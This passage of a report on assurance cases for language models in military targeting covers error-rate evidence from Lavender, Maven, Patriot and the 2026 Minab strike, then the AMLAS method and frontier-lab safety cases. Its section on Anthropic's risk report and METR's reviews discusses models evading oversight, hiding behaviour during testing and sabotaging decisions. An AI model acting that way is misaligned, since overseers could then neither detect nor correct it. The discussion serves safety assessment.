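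Checking whether a quotation supports the statement requires judging meaning, so developers often give the task to another language model. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges of other models' answers. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger when both models came from the same company. A military could still use such a judge to find some errors, but it should first test the judge on answers that people have checked, to measure how many errors it catches.

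A program can check more of the model's output if the model fills in a form instead of writing a paragraph. The form could contain a grid reference, the time of the latest sighting, document numbers, and an identity number for the person in place of a name. The program can then compare each field with a database. An identity number prevents later tools from confusing two men with the same name, although the model may still enter the wrong number.

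Forms can also cause errors. A remark that a family has moved back into a house is lost if the form has no field for it. A required field for "civilians present" helps, but only if the model can enter "unknown", since otherwise it has to guess. Models can also fill in forms inaccurately. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a system that extracted materials, values and units from scientific papers by repeatedly prompting a model to correct its own work. Its precision was around 90 percent, so about one in ten of the items it extracted was wrong.

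Plans are easier to check than intelligence, because conventional software can test them against physics and weather. A verified program can confirm that the aircraft has enough fuel and the weapon suits the conditions, regardless of how the model produced the plan. In the Air Force's planning experiments, such a program could have rejected the infrared-guided weapon that a tool chose for cloudy weather, but it would not have caught an otherwise sound plan to bomb the wrong building.

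## What records from war can show

Armed forces have used AI in targeting for years, but no public record contains a failure rate for a language model that an assessor could use instead of estimating one from tests. The percentages people quote come from older classifiers, programs that sort people or objects into categories, and much of the other evidence comes from officers who spoke anonymously. A few cases from war can still serve as defeaters.

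### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on an Israeli system called Lavender, relying on six unnamed intelligence officers. Lavender is a classifier, not a language model. It scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage it marked 37,000 of them as potential targets. An officer quoted by Airwars spent 20 seconds on each target and felt like no more than "a stamp of approval".

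According to Abraham's sources, the army approved the use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 percent had ties to Hamas. A random sample is the right method for estimating an error rate. If the staff checked 300 names and 30 were wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7 and 14 percent. At 10 percent, a list of 37,000 people would include 3,700 who were wrongly identified.

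The staff presumably judged each name from the same kind of intelligence that Lavender used, so they could repeat its mistakes. They were also checking for a tie to Hamas, which does not by itself make someone a lawful target. The definition of an operative also changed over time, and the sources said that when it was broad, the system flagged police officers and civil defence workers. If 10 percent of the first 20,000 names were wrong, and a looser definition added 17,000 names of which 30 percent were wrong, the list would contain 7,100 errors. The error rate would be 19 percent, but staff would still be quoting 10 percent.

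The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examine each target independently.

### The "payment" error

In February 2025 the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of the best-known translation error from Gaza. The Arabic word for the grip on a grenade launcher's tube can also mean "payment". Translation software mistranslated the word, and the person checking its work missed the mistake at first. The officer happened to be there and caught it. Otherwise, people who had only talked about money could have ended up on target lists.

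In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf retells the story as a confusion between "payment" and "payload" and attributes it to a large language model. The officer spoke only of machine translation, so a language model may or may not have been responsible. In an assurance case, the episode is a defeater for any claim that a checker reliably catches material errors. The episode can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody has published how many calls the software translated.

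### Maven's accuracy figures

Project Maven's image recognition correctly identified about 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeats. In adverse conditions, such as bad weather, Maven's figure fell below 30 percent. Airwars gives the same figure for desert terrain like western Iraq. An assessor would need to know which is right, because wars in desert and snow have different operational profiles.

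The figures also don't separate missing a tank, which rarely kills a civilian, from labelling a bus as a tank, which can. Khlaaf cites a reliability of 30 to 60 percent to argue that AI targeting is not very different from indiscriminate targeting. If that range comes from these image recognition tests, it can't be used to judge how well Claude ranked targets in 2026.

Officials more often quote speed. Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then directed the agency that runs Maven, said Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. He also said that a team of 20 using it had outperformed the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, but neither claim comes with an error rate.

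### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The American Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was the British Tornado mentioned earlier. On April 2, 2003, another Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Nathan White. Patriot used conventional software that engineers had tested for years.

The British inquiry found that the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radar missile were too broad and that the Tornado's identification signal had probably failed. The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused more on recognising threats than on spotting false alarms. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained its operators to trust the software.

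John Hawley, a psychologist who studied the shootings for the Army, counted 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, which is an error rate of 18 percent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, which puts the rate at one in a million or lower. A crew deciding whether to believe the screen should care about the 18 percent error rate, though a pilot would care most about the rate per sortie.

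### Claude in the Iran war

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on February 28, 2026. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), Claude had been part of the Maven Smart System since late 2024. With the combined system, commanders could ask for lists of targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could go through the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. These uses fall mainly under function (b), nominating or ranking targets, and partly under function (a), summarising intelligence.

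Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March that Maven also identified the unit best placed to strike and generated courses of action. He was describing Maven as a whole. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* explains that Maven is a platform for many tools, some of them AI, which do jobs from tracking objects to estimating collateral damage. An error in Maven may therefore come from a tool other than Claude.

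*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Over 38 days the campaign reached 13,000 strikes, an average of about 340 a day. Other accounts, including RUSI's, say that the military *struck* 1,000 targets on the first day. If it struck 1,000, reviewers rejected almost nothing if Maven had proposed 1,000 targets, but four out of five if it had proposed 5,000. It is unclear from public sources which scenario is closer to what happened.

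The White House said that all the targets were legitimate, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said people always make the final decision to shoot. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days, according to Shoker and Dorsey. That total is not an error rate, because the law permits some incidental harm and nobody has separated the strikes that relied on AI from those that did not.

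### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during classes. The local prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, 120 of them pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). A UN fact-finding mission counted 157.

The main cause was fairly clearly outdated data. Central Command took the coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database that still listed the school as part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound, although a wall had separated the two for about ten years. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays Los Angeles Times reporting.

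Several safeguards might have caught the error. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence for "expediency". Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site, according to Bloomberg's sources, cited in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). It is unclear whether anyone started the optional vetting that checks the intelligence behind a target. A rush to produce targets can cause several such safeguards to fail at once, which is a common-cause failure.

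In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States struck the school and that the strike was a war crime (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission rejected the claim that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. The State Department said it did not consider the findings credible.

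AI's contribution is much less certain. In March, Central Command declined to say whether AI had a role, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The table gives the main statements from that month onward.

| When reported | Who | What they said | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Unnamed officials | New technology was unlikely to be the cause; it was human error | Klare |
| By October 2026 | Unnamed people involved in the internal review | Maven recommended the site, and some staff trusted its recommendations too much | EconoTimes |
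| October 2026 | Unnamed sources on the Pentagon's unpublished report | The strike rested on flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI | Crust News |
| October 2026 | David Petraeus, a retired general, giving a personal view | AI helped with targeting, but a person made the decision | EconoTimes |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published its report by early December 2026. The outdated record is well documented, but the evidence for AI's role still comes from anonymous accounts. Only the account relayed by EconoTimes says that Maven recommended the site, and it does not identify Claude as the part of Maven that did so. The account in Crust News mentions overreliance on AI but does not name a system.

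Even a perfect language model could have recommended the school if it worked from that database. Its output would have matched its source, so a test that compares outputs with sources would not have detected the error. Planners with the same database and no AI might have chosen the site anyway. In that case, the strike would not count as a wrongful engagement caused by a model's output, although the model would have done nothing to prevent it. An investigator could determine whether the model caused the strike from a record of how the site got onto the list.

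After the strike, Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, citing Bloomberg. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian, but it still cannot correct the authoritative databases. The military could test the changes by labelling known schools as bases in a copy of the database and counting how many of these errors Maven flags, but no such result is public.

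### Anthropic's refusal and the change of models

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses of Claude: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which are function (c). Its stated reason for excluding the weapons was that current frontier models are not reliable enough to run them, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026. He also wrote that such weapons might one day prove important for defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable.

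The Pentagon insisted that software it buys be available for "all lawful purposes". It rejected Anthropic's terms and designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two were still in court in September. US forces kept using Claude in Iran after the designation, according to Airwars.

Neither side publicly gave a failure rate. If Claude is too unreliable to strike without approval, as Anthropic holds, then using it to nominate targets is safe only to the extent that officers catch its errors, and nobody has published how many they catch. The Pentagon's position doesn't settle reliability either, because the law of targeting sets no error rate, so a lawful use may still be unreliable.

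The military then moved to other models. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the work had moved and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The Maven work had moved "months ago". According to Michael, Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both. These reports cover only preference and speed, and a model that is fast and pleasant to use can still make more material errors.

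Suppose Central Command had checked 299 of Claude's target assessments and found no material error, which would be enough to rule out an error rate of 1 percent. That result would not apply to ChatGPT or Grok. Reviewers would also need retesting, since people who had learned to spot Claude's typical errors might miss another model's.

The 299 cases would still be useful. If analysts had recorded the right answers, they could run the new model on the same cases and would only have to compare results. Using several models multiplies the work, however. Three models doing three jobs make nine combinations, and ruling out a 1 percent error rate for each would take 2,691 error-free trials in all. Michael has a good reason for wanting several suppliers, since a single one may fall behind, but an assurance case needs evidence for each of them.

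The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of release. One analyst could do the checking for a claim of a 1 percent error rate in roughly a working month, and ten could do it for a claim of one error in 1,000 in the same time, so the deadline is more realistic than it may seem. Kane and Chaudhry's stronger complaint is that the Pentagon raised the number of AI vendors on its most secret networks from one to eight without a matching increase in evaluation staff and infrastructure.

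### Turning incidents into a failure rate

The UN mission examined two American strikes in Iran, one at Minab and one on a sports facility in Lamerd. These two cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Dividing two by the total of 13,000 strikes gives 0.00015, which lies in the SIL 3 band, but this rate would be valid only if someone had investigated the other 12,998 strikes and found nothing wrong. An assessor of Claude would also need to divide by the number of its outputs, including those that officers rejected, rather than the number of strikes. No public source gives the number of outputs.

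The military often cannot tell whether AI was involved in a strike. In February 2024, US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that computer vision had helped to find them. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the military later accepted that the strike had killed a civilian. When Airwars asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was no indication it had been used, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American civilian-harm assessments, and none examined the targeting technology.

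The truth about a target may also remain uncertain. Investigators could establish that the building in Minab was a school because it had pupils and teachers. A man killed alone in a car is much harder to classify, and the file identifying him as a fighter may be the only evidence. If assessors count such cases as correct until someone proves otherwise, they will underestimate the error rate.

Secrecy further limits what these records can show. The Defense Intelligence Agency almost always reviews all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike, but Cohen's sources said that nobody had ordered this review for Minab by early July and that Central Command had "locked down" its findings. A US official said instead that an independent investigation was meant to replace the review. Either way, only a handful of officers could learn from the interviews while strikes continued. Reporters mostly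 hear about errors that killed many people or that an insider wanted known, and officials mostly release figures on speed, so neither source provides a random sample.

Statisticians can partly correct for incidents that nobody reported. If two groups search for wrongful strikes independently, then

estimated total = (found by group 1 × found by group 2) ÷ found by both.

Suppose the military finds 12 wrongful strikes and outside investigators find 15, with six on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 15 ÷ 6 = 30. The two lists contain 21 different strikes, so neither group found about nine. The estimate will be too low if both groups tend to find the same kinds of strike, such as one on a school, and to miss others, such as one that kills someone in a remote house.

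A random audit avoids that problem. If auditors investigated 300 of the 13,000 strikes, chosen at random, and found six to be wrongful, the estimated rate would be 2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval would be 0.7 to 4.3 percent, or roughly 100 to 560 wrongful strikes in the campaign. Even with that wide range, the audit would be far better evidence of the rate than leaks, however many there were.

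### What an incident log would need

Amnesty International UK wants investigators of the Minab strike to examine how the military may have used AI at each step, from gathering intelligence to taking precautions. They can do that only if the system kept records at the time. The Senate's proposed repository of failures and near misses would help, but calculating a failure rate also requires a record of how often the system was used.

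| What to record | Why an assessor needs it |
|---|---|
| Every output, including those that officers rejected | To calculate a rate |
| The model's version, settings, instructions and supplied documents | To keep evidence on different versions apart, and to rerun cases on a new model |
| The source and date of each piece of intelligence | To distinguish a model's error from an old database entry |
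| Who reviewed the output, for how long, and which sources they opened | To estimate how many errors reviewers miss at a given workload |
| Every warning, and who overrode it | To distinguish a safeguard that failed from one that staff bypassed |
| The outcome, who judged it and how certain they were | To count errors without hiding the disputed cases |

Software can fill in nearly all of the first five rows. People have to fill in the last row, which makes the log usable as evidence. For al-Rawi's death, the first two rows would have contained the answer that Central Command could not give. For Minab, the third and fifth would show how old the record was and who dismissed the alert.

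Officers may report fewer near misses if they expect to be punished for them. Civil aviation deals with this by giving some protection to people who report their own mistakes, and a military could do the same for everything short of recklessness. The log of near misses would have to stay secret, since an enemy could use it to find the model's weaknesses, but an assessor with security clearance from outside the command could still read it.

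### Who would collect the data

The American offices best placed to do this work have shrunk. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational test office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and end its contractor support. The January 2026 strategy created a board that can waive testing requirements not set by law. The White House's June memorandum makes assurance one of its four pillars, but Kane and Chaudhry note that the memorandum names no office to do the work and provides no money for it.

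The Pentagon's office for responsible AI has similar trouble. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the office had filled three of its ten posts as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were incomplete. The working council that coordinates the plan did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other priorities had interfered, including writing guidance for generative AI.

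The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which studies how to avoid civilian harm, shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to Shoker and Dorsey. If auditing each strike in a random sample of 300 took one person two working days, which is optimistic, 40 people could finish in three weeks, while nine would need more than three months.

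## Assurance cases already written for AI

No public assurance case appears to exist for a generative model in targeting. The closest examples are a University of York method for machine-learning components and the reports in which AI companies argue that their own models will not cause a catastrophe. Ordinary military safety cases are also relevant, particularly the one for the Nimrod, which was disastrously wrong. The few cases that state a failure rate are for narrow tasks, such as spotting wildfires from a satellite.

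### From a hazard to a requirement

York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), is meant for a model with one job, such as recognising pedestrians. The team starts with a hazard of the whole system, works out how the model could contribute to it, and turns that into a testable requirement.

Habli and colleagues give an example from intensive care. Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Researchers trained a model to recommend doses. The hazard was a sudden change in dose, because a rapid cut can make blood pressure collapse and a rapid increase can disturb the heartbeat. They counted any change above 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute as large, and compared the model's recommendations with what clinicians had done in the same 2,160 cases.

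| Who chose the dose | Cases with a large change | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 | 3% |
| Original model | 756 | 35% |
| Retrained model | 170 | 8% |

The researchers reduced the rate of large dose changes from 35 to 8 percent by giving the model the relative change in dose as an input and adding a term to its training objective that penalized large changes. A reader can follow the reasoning from the patient's blood pressure to that term. But the retrained model still made large changes almost three times as often as clinicians, and the example sets no limit for an acceptable rate. It also counts large changes rather than injuries, and some large changes may have been right for the patient.

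The wildfire example does set limits. In it, a neural network on a satellite looks for fires and alerts the emergency services. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, so the system must detect 95 percent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures, locate each to within 200 metres, and report it within three hours of its start. The other hazard is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist, so the system may raise no more than 52 false alarms a month, the average for an existing alert service.

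Requirements for the network can be calculated. For example, if 2 percent of alerts were lost on the way to the ground (an invented figure), the network would have to find 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 97 percent, of the fires.

### Where a language model breaks the chain

AMLAS has six stages. The table compares the sepsis model with a language model that translates intercepted calls. The entries for the language model, and the last entry for the sepsis model, are illustrations.

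| Stage | Sepsis model | Language model translating intercepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Connect the model to system hazards | A sudden change of dose could injure a patient | A wrong address could lead to a wrongful strike |
| 2. Set safety requirements | Limit changes above 0.75 | "No material errors" |
| 3. Justify the data | Patient records that the team can examine | Training data that the vendor chose and rarely shows to customers |
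| 4. Justify the training | A penalty for large changes | General training by the vendor, perhaps with some adjustment by the customer |
| 5. Verify the model | Count large changes | Linguists check a sample of calls |
| 6. Deploy and monitor | Check that the advice stays safe on a real ward | Log outputs and retest after every update |

The chain breaks at stage 2. A program can tell whether a dose changed by more than 0.75, but whether a translation error is material depends on what somebody later does with the translation. A remark that a family has moved back into a house is trivial until a planner considers bombing the house. The model may have left the remark out of its translation a week earlier, when nobody could have known that it mattered. The vendor, who trained the model for general purposes, knew even less about how the customer would use it.

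Stages 3 and 4 are a problem of access, which a contract could partly solve. Stage 2 is harder, and the practical answer is probably to give the model a narrower job. A team can specify and test "Copy every place name, date and negation from this call into a form", but not "Summarise what is important". The narrower tool is less useful, though, and analysts with a general chatbot on the same screen will use the chatbot for questions the form leaves out.

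For the verification stage, York researchers degraded test images step by step with haze, blur and lower contrast, and recorded when each image classifier failed. Which classifier did best depended on how thick the haze was. A military could similarly add increasing line noise to verified recordings to find the level at which a translation model starts to invent things. That measured level could then be the limit above which a guard declines noisy calls.

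### The BIG argument

An AMLAS case covers only the model. The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") places that case inside two larger arguments. The first is about the whole system, including hazards, monitoring and human oversight. The second, above it, is an ethical argument about whether the benefits and risks are fairly shared. A case for a general-purpose model can replace or support the AMLAS case.

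The system argument has to describe how people actually work. Habli and colleagues cite a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care, where the written procedure requires a prescription first. In an emergency, nurses may give the drug on a doctor's verbal instruction and get the prescription later. Software that required the prescription first would block them. The same gap between procedure and practice can defeat a safeguard. In one account of the Minab strike, senior commanders bypassed database warnings. If that account is right, an assurance case that assumed staff heed every warning would not have covered the system as it was used.

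The ethical argument would be very awkward to use in a targeting case, because one of its claims is that no group bears a system's risks without sharing in its benefits. Civilians near a target are usually in that position. Anyone writing the case could reply that these civilians benefit if the tool reduces the number of wrongful strikes, but would then have to show that it does. Otherwise they would have to admit that the claim is false and defend the tool on other grounds, such as military necessity.

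For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt a proposal by Clymer and colleagues (2024). The proposal offers four possible arguments: that a model is unable to cause an unacceptable outcome, that controls would stop it, that it behaves in a trustworthy way, or that credible AI advisers oversee it. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that this work is at an early stage and that no independent reviewer had yet examined it. They also say the field urgently needs case studies of actual AI systems.

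### What the AI companies claim

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, mostly use the first two of those arguments. OpenAI splits them between a Capabilities Report on whether a model has crossed a threshold of dangerous ability and a Safeguards Report on the protections. An internal group reviews both and advises the company's leaders on release.

The first argument stops holding as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. This means that, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. From then on, the case for releasing it depended on safeguards.

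Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases and two reviews, one before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. OpenAI also said it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. An assessor would also want to know how often the company's monitoring detects something worth stopping.

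Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models will probably not cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The report makes eight main claims.

| Claim about | Anthropic's grade |
|---|---|
| 1. Models having strong covert capabilities (the ability to evade oversight unnoticed) | Unlikely |
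| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3. Unknown, severe misalignment across most situations | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment in particular situations | Low |
| 5. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from known misalignment, or unknown misalignment in particular situations | Likely |
| 6. Mitigation of catastrophic harm from unknown misalignment across most situations | Somewhat likely |
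| 7. Threat modelling | Sufficient |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that someone engineers on purpose | Low |

The argument is laid out clearly enough for a critic to see where to attack it. Several later claims depend on claim 1, because a lack of observed misbehaviour is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it. If claim 1 is false, much of the evidence for the other claims no longer supports them.

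However, the grades are words, which are hard to combine. In claims 3 and 6, "very unlikely" could reasonably mean 5 percent and "somewhat likely" 60 percent. The chance that such misalignment exists and nobody mitigates the harm would then be 0.05 × 0.4, or one in 50. The same words could also reasonably mean 0.1 percent and 80 percent, which would make the chance 0.001 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its grade for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A reader can't tell from these grades whether the risk doubled or rose tenfold.

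The same post reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. Anthropic had not noticed the gap at the time, and it revised its past assessment for the worse as a result. An assurance case can therefore describe a safeguard as designed while part of it is not working. A military that relies on a no-strike check should regularly plant a violation to test whether the check still blocks it.

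### METR's reviews

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of these arguments. In May 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's February report, in which Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic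 withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A conclusion can be true even if the case for it is poor. A reviewer who reported only "we agree" would have left out the more useful finding, that the case was poor. If the models are safe because they are limited, the conclusion may not hold for the next model.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's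 early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks talk of auditing safety cases is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra wants outsiders to produce more evidence first and publish as much of it as they can. This argument partly applies to targeting, where there is also little evidence to audit, but an enemy could use any evidence that was published. Assessors with security clearance could see unpublished evidence, but the wider scientific community could not check the assessors, and Cotra expects such checking to be one of the main benefits of openness.

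### Borrowing the name

Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have borrowed the term "safety case" but dropped what made safety cases useful, which was a specified use and a threshold that society has already set. They object that Google DeepMind's framework uses a safety case to set a robustness target, when the target should come first. They also point to claims that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", which leave "catastrophe" undefined and give no number.

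They draw a comparison with aircraft, where regulators certify a particular design against particular requirements and issue no certificate for vehicles in general. They fear that a familiar name will mislead the officers responsible for military risk into thinking that a model complies with standards it has never met.

OpenAI partly concedes the point by acknowledging that it is hard to make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, which it attributes to the complexity that emerges at each new level of ability. The developers' best reply, though, comes from Habli and colleagues, who are safety engineers themselves. Some abilities, such as undermining oversight or hiding behaviour during testing, are worrying wherever the model is used. It is more efficient for the developer to show once that a model lacks them than for every hospital and army to find out separately.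 Habli and colleagues would still wait until somebody has decided what the model is for before assessing whether it is "safe".

That reply seems right about catastrophes, but it doesn't answer the charge for targeting. Anthropic's report lists undermining the decisions of major governments as one route to catastrophe, but its argument covers a model that sabotages those decisions, not one that gives the wrong street by mistake. Inability, which makes a model safer when the risk is that it helps build a biological weapon, can make it more dangerous in targeting, where it may fail to follow the local dialect of the people whose speech it processes. A military could use a vendor's case as evidence that the model is unlikely to deceive its operators, but would still need its own case for unintentional errors.

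### The Nimrod safety case

A specified use and an experienced author are not enough either. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and reached a very hot air duct in a compartment next to a fuel tank.

The aircraft's manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence project team had produced a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The safety case listed a fire in that compartment as a hazard but graded the risk as tolerable. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review called the case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

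In The Nimrod Review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that most people involved in the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork. BAE Systems handed over its work with more than 40 percent of the hazards still "open" and more than 30 percent "unclassified", and did not make this clear to its customer. QinetiQ did not properly check the work. In November 2004, during the project, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and nobody drew the right conclusion.

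It is easy to make the same assumption about a language model used in targeting. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots without disaster, and an officer who has used one at home for two years will find it natural to think the military version is basically fine. If the Pentagon also adopts models within 30 days of release, the people who write the assurance case will be under pressure to justify a decision already made.

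### Making a case easier to distrust

Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", and he wanted them to be short, readable and written by the people who operate the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority as an independent regulator in 2010. Researchers have since developed the use of explicit defeaters, which are stated reasons that a claim in the case might be false. For the Nimrod, a useful defeater would have been "fuel can reach the hot duct in flight". The team writing the safety case would have had to answer it with drawings and leak records, or show the person signing the case that it was unresolved.

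Independent challenge works only if the challenger has time, access and something to lose by being wrong. QinetiQ's title of independent adviser did not help. Anthropic's August report includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which may catch errors in the reasoning but is hardly independent, because Claude is closely related to the models being assessed. For a targeting tool, the challenger should come from outside both the vendor and the command that wants the tool, and should be able to publish a disagreement, at least to other cleared officials.

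Stating confidence is the least settled of the remedies. If confidence is measured by the share of doubts eliminated, a case that has answered eight of ten doubts scores eight out of ten. An author can inflate that score by splitting one answered doubt into five. The score also ignores how serious each doubt is, so the two left unanswered may be the ones that could get people killed.

Another method adds up the doubts about each piece of evidence. If a conclusion needs ten pieces of evidence and an assessor is 95 percent sure of each, the total doubt could be as high as 10 × 5 = 50 percent. If the doubts are independent, the total is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. A long argument can therefore deserve little trust even if each step is convincing.

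A third method combines confidence with the failure rate. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than *r*, and let *w* be the worst rate that is possible if the case is wrong. Then

chance of failure on the next demand ≤ c × r + (1 − c) × w.

| Confidence in the case (c) | Claimed rate (r) | Worst rate if the case is wrong (w) | Upper limit on the chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
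| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 | about 1 in 9 |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 99% | 1 in 100 | 1 | about 1 in 50 |
| 90% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 53 |

The second row takes ten times as much testing as the first but gives almost the same result, because the doubt about the case outweighs the claimed rate. The third row requires the assessor to be wrong about such cases only once in 100, and after Nimrod it is hard to see who could promise that. The last row gets a slightly better result by combining modest confidence with separate evidence that the model could not be wrong more than one time in ten. A few dozen live cases, checked by linguists who had no part in the original tests, would provide much of that evidence.

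## A trial assurance case with numbers

Suppose an army wants a language model to translate and summarise intercepted calls and text messages. An analyst who does not speak the language reads the summaries and may propose a target based on them. This is function (a), the easiest of the three to write a case for, because a linguist can check a summary against the original. The army, the tool and the case are invented, and every number is an assumption unless the text names its source.

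### The claim and its setting

The top claim reads:

*For calls and messages in one named dialect from one named district, version 4 of the tool, together with its safeguards, leaves at most one uncaught material error in 10,000 items.*

An item is one call or message. An error is uncaught if it is still in the summary when the analyst accepts it. A noise detector sends bad recordings straight to linguists, no analyst reviews more than 150 items in a shift, and nobody changes the model, its instructions or its settings. If the army moves the tool to the next district, the claim no longer applies.

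| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Items per month | 10,000 |
| Items in which the model makes a material error | 2% |
| Share of errors that each of the three safeguards misses | 10% |
| Time an analyst spends reviewing an item | 2 minutes |
| Time a linguist needs to check an item against the original | 15 minutes |
| Uncaught errors that lead to a wrongful strike | 1 in 50 |

At the limit, the unit has one uncaught error a month and one wrongful strike about every four years. The trial case assumes that someone with the authority to set the limit has accepted these rates.

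### Seven supporting claims

| Subject | Claim | Evidence needed | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
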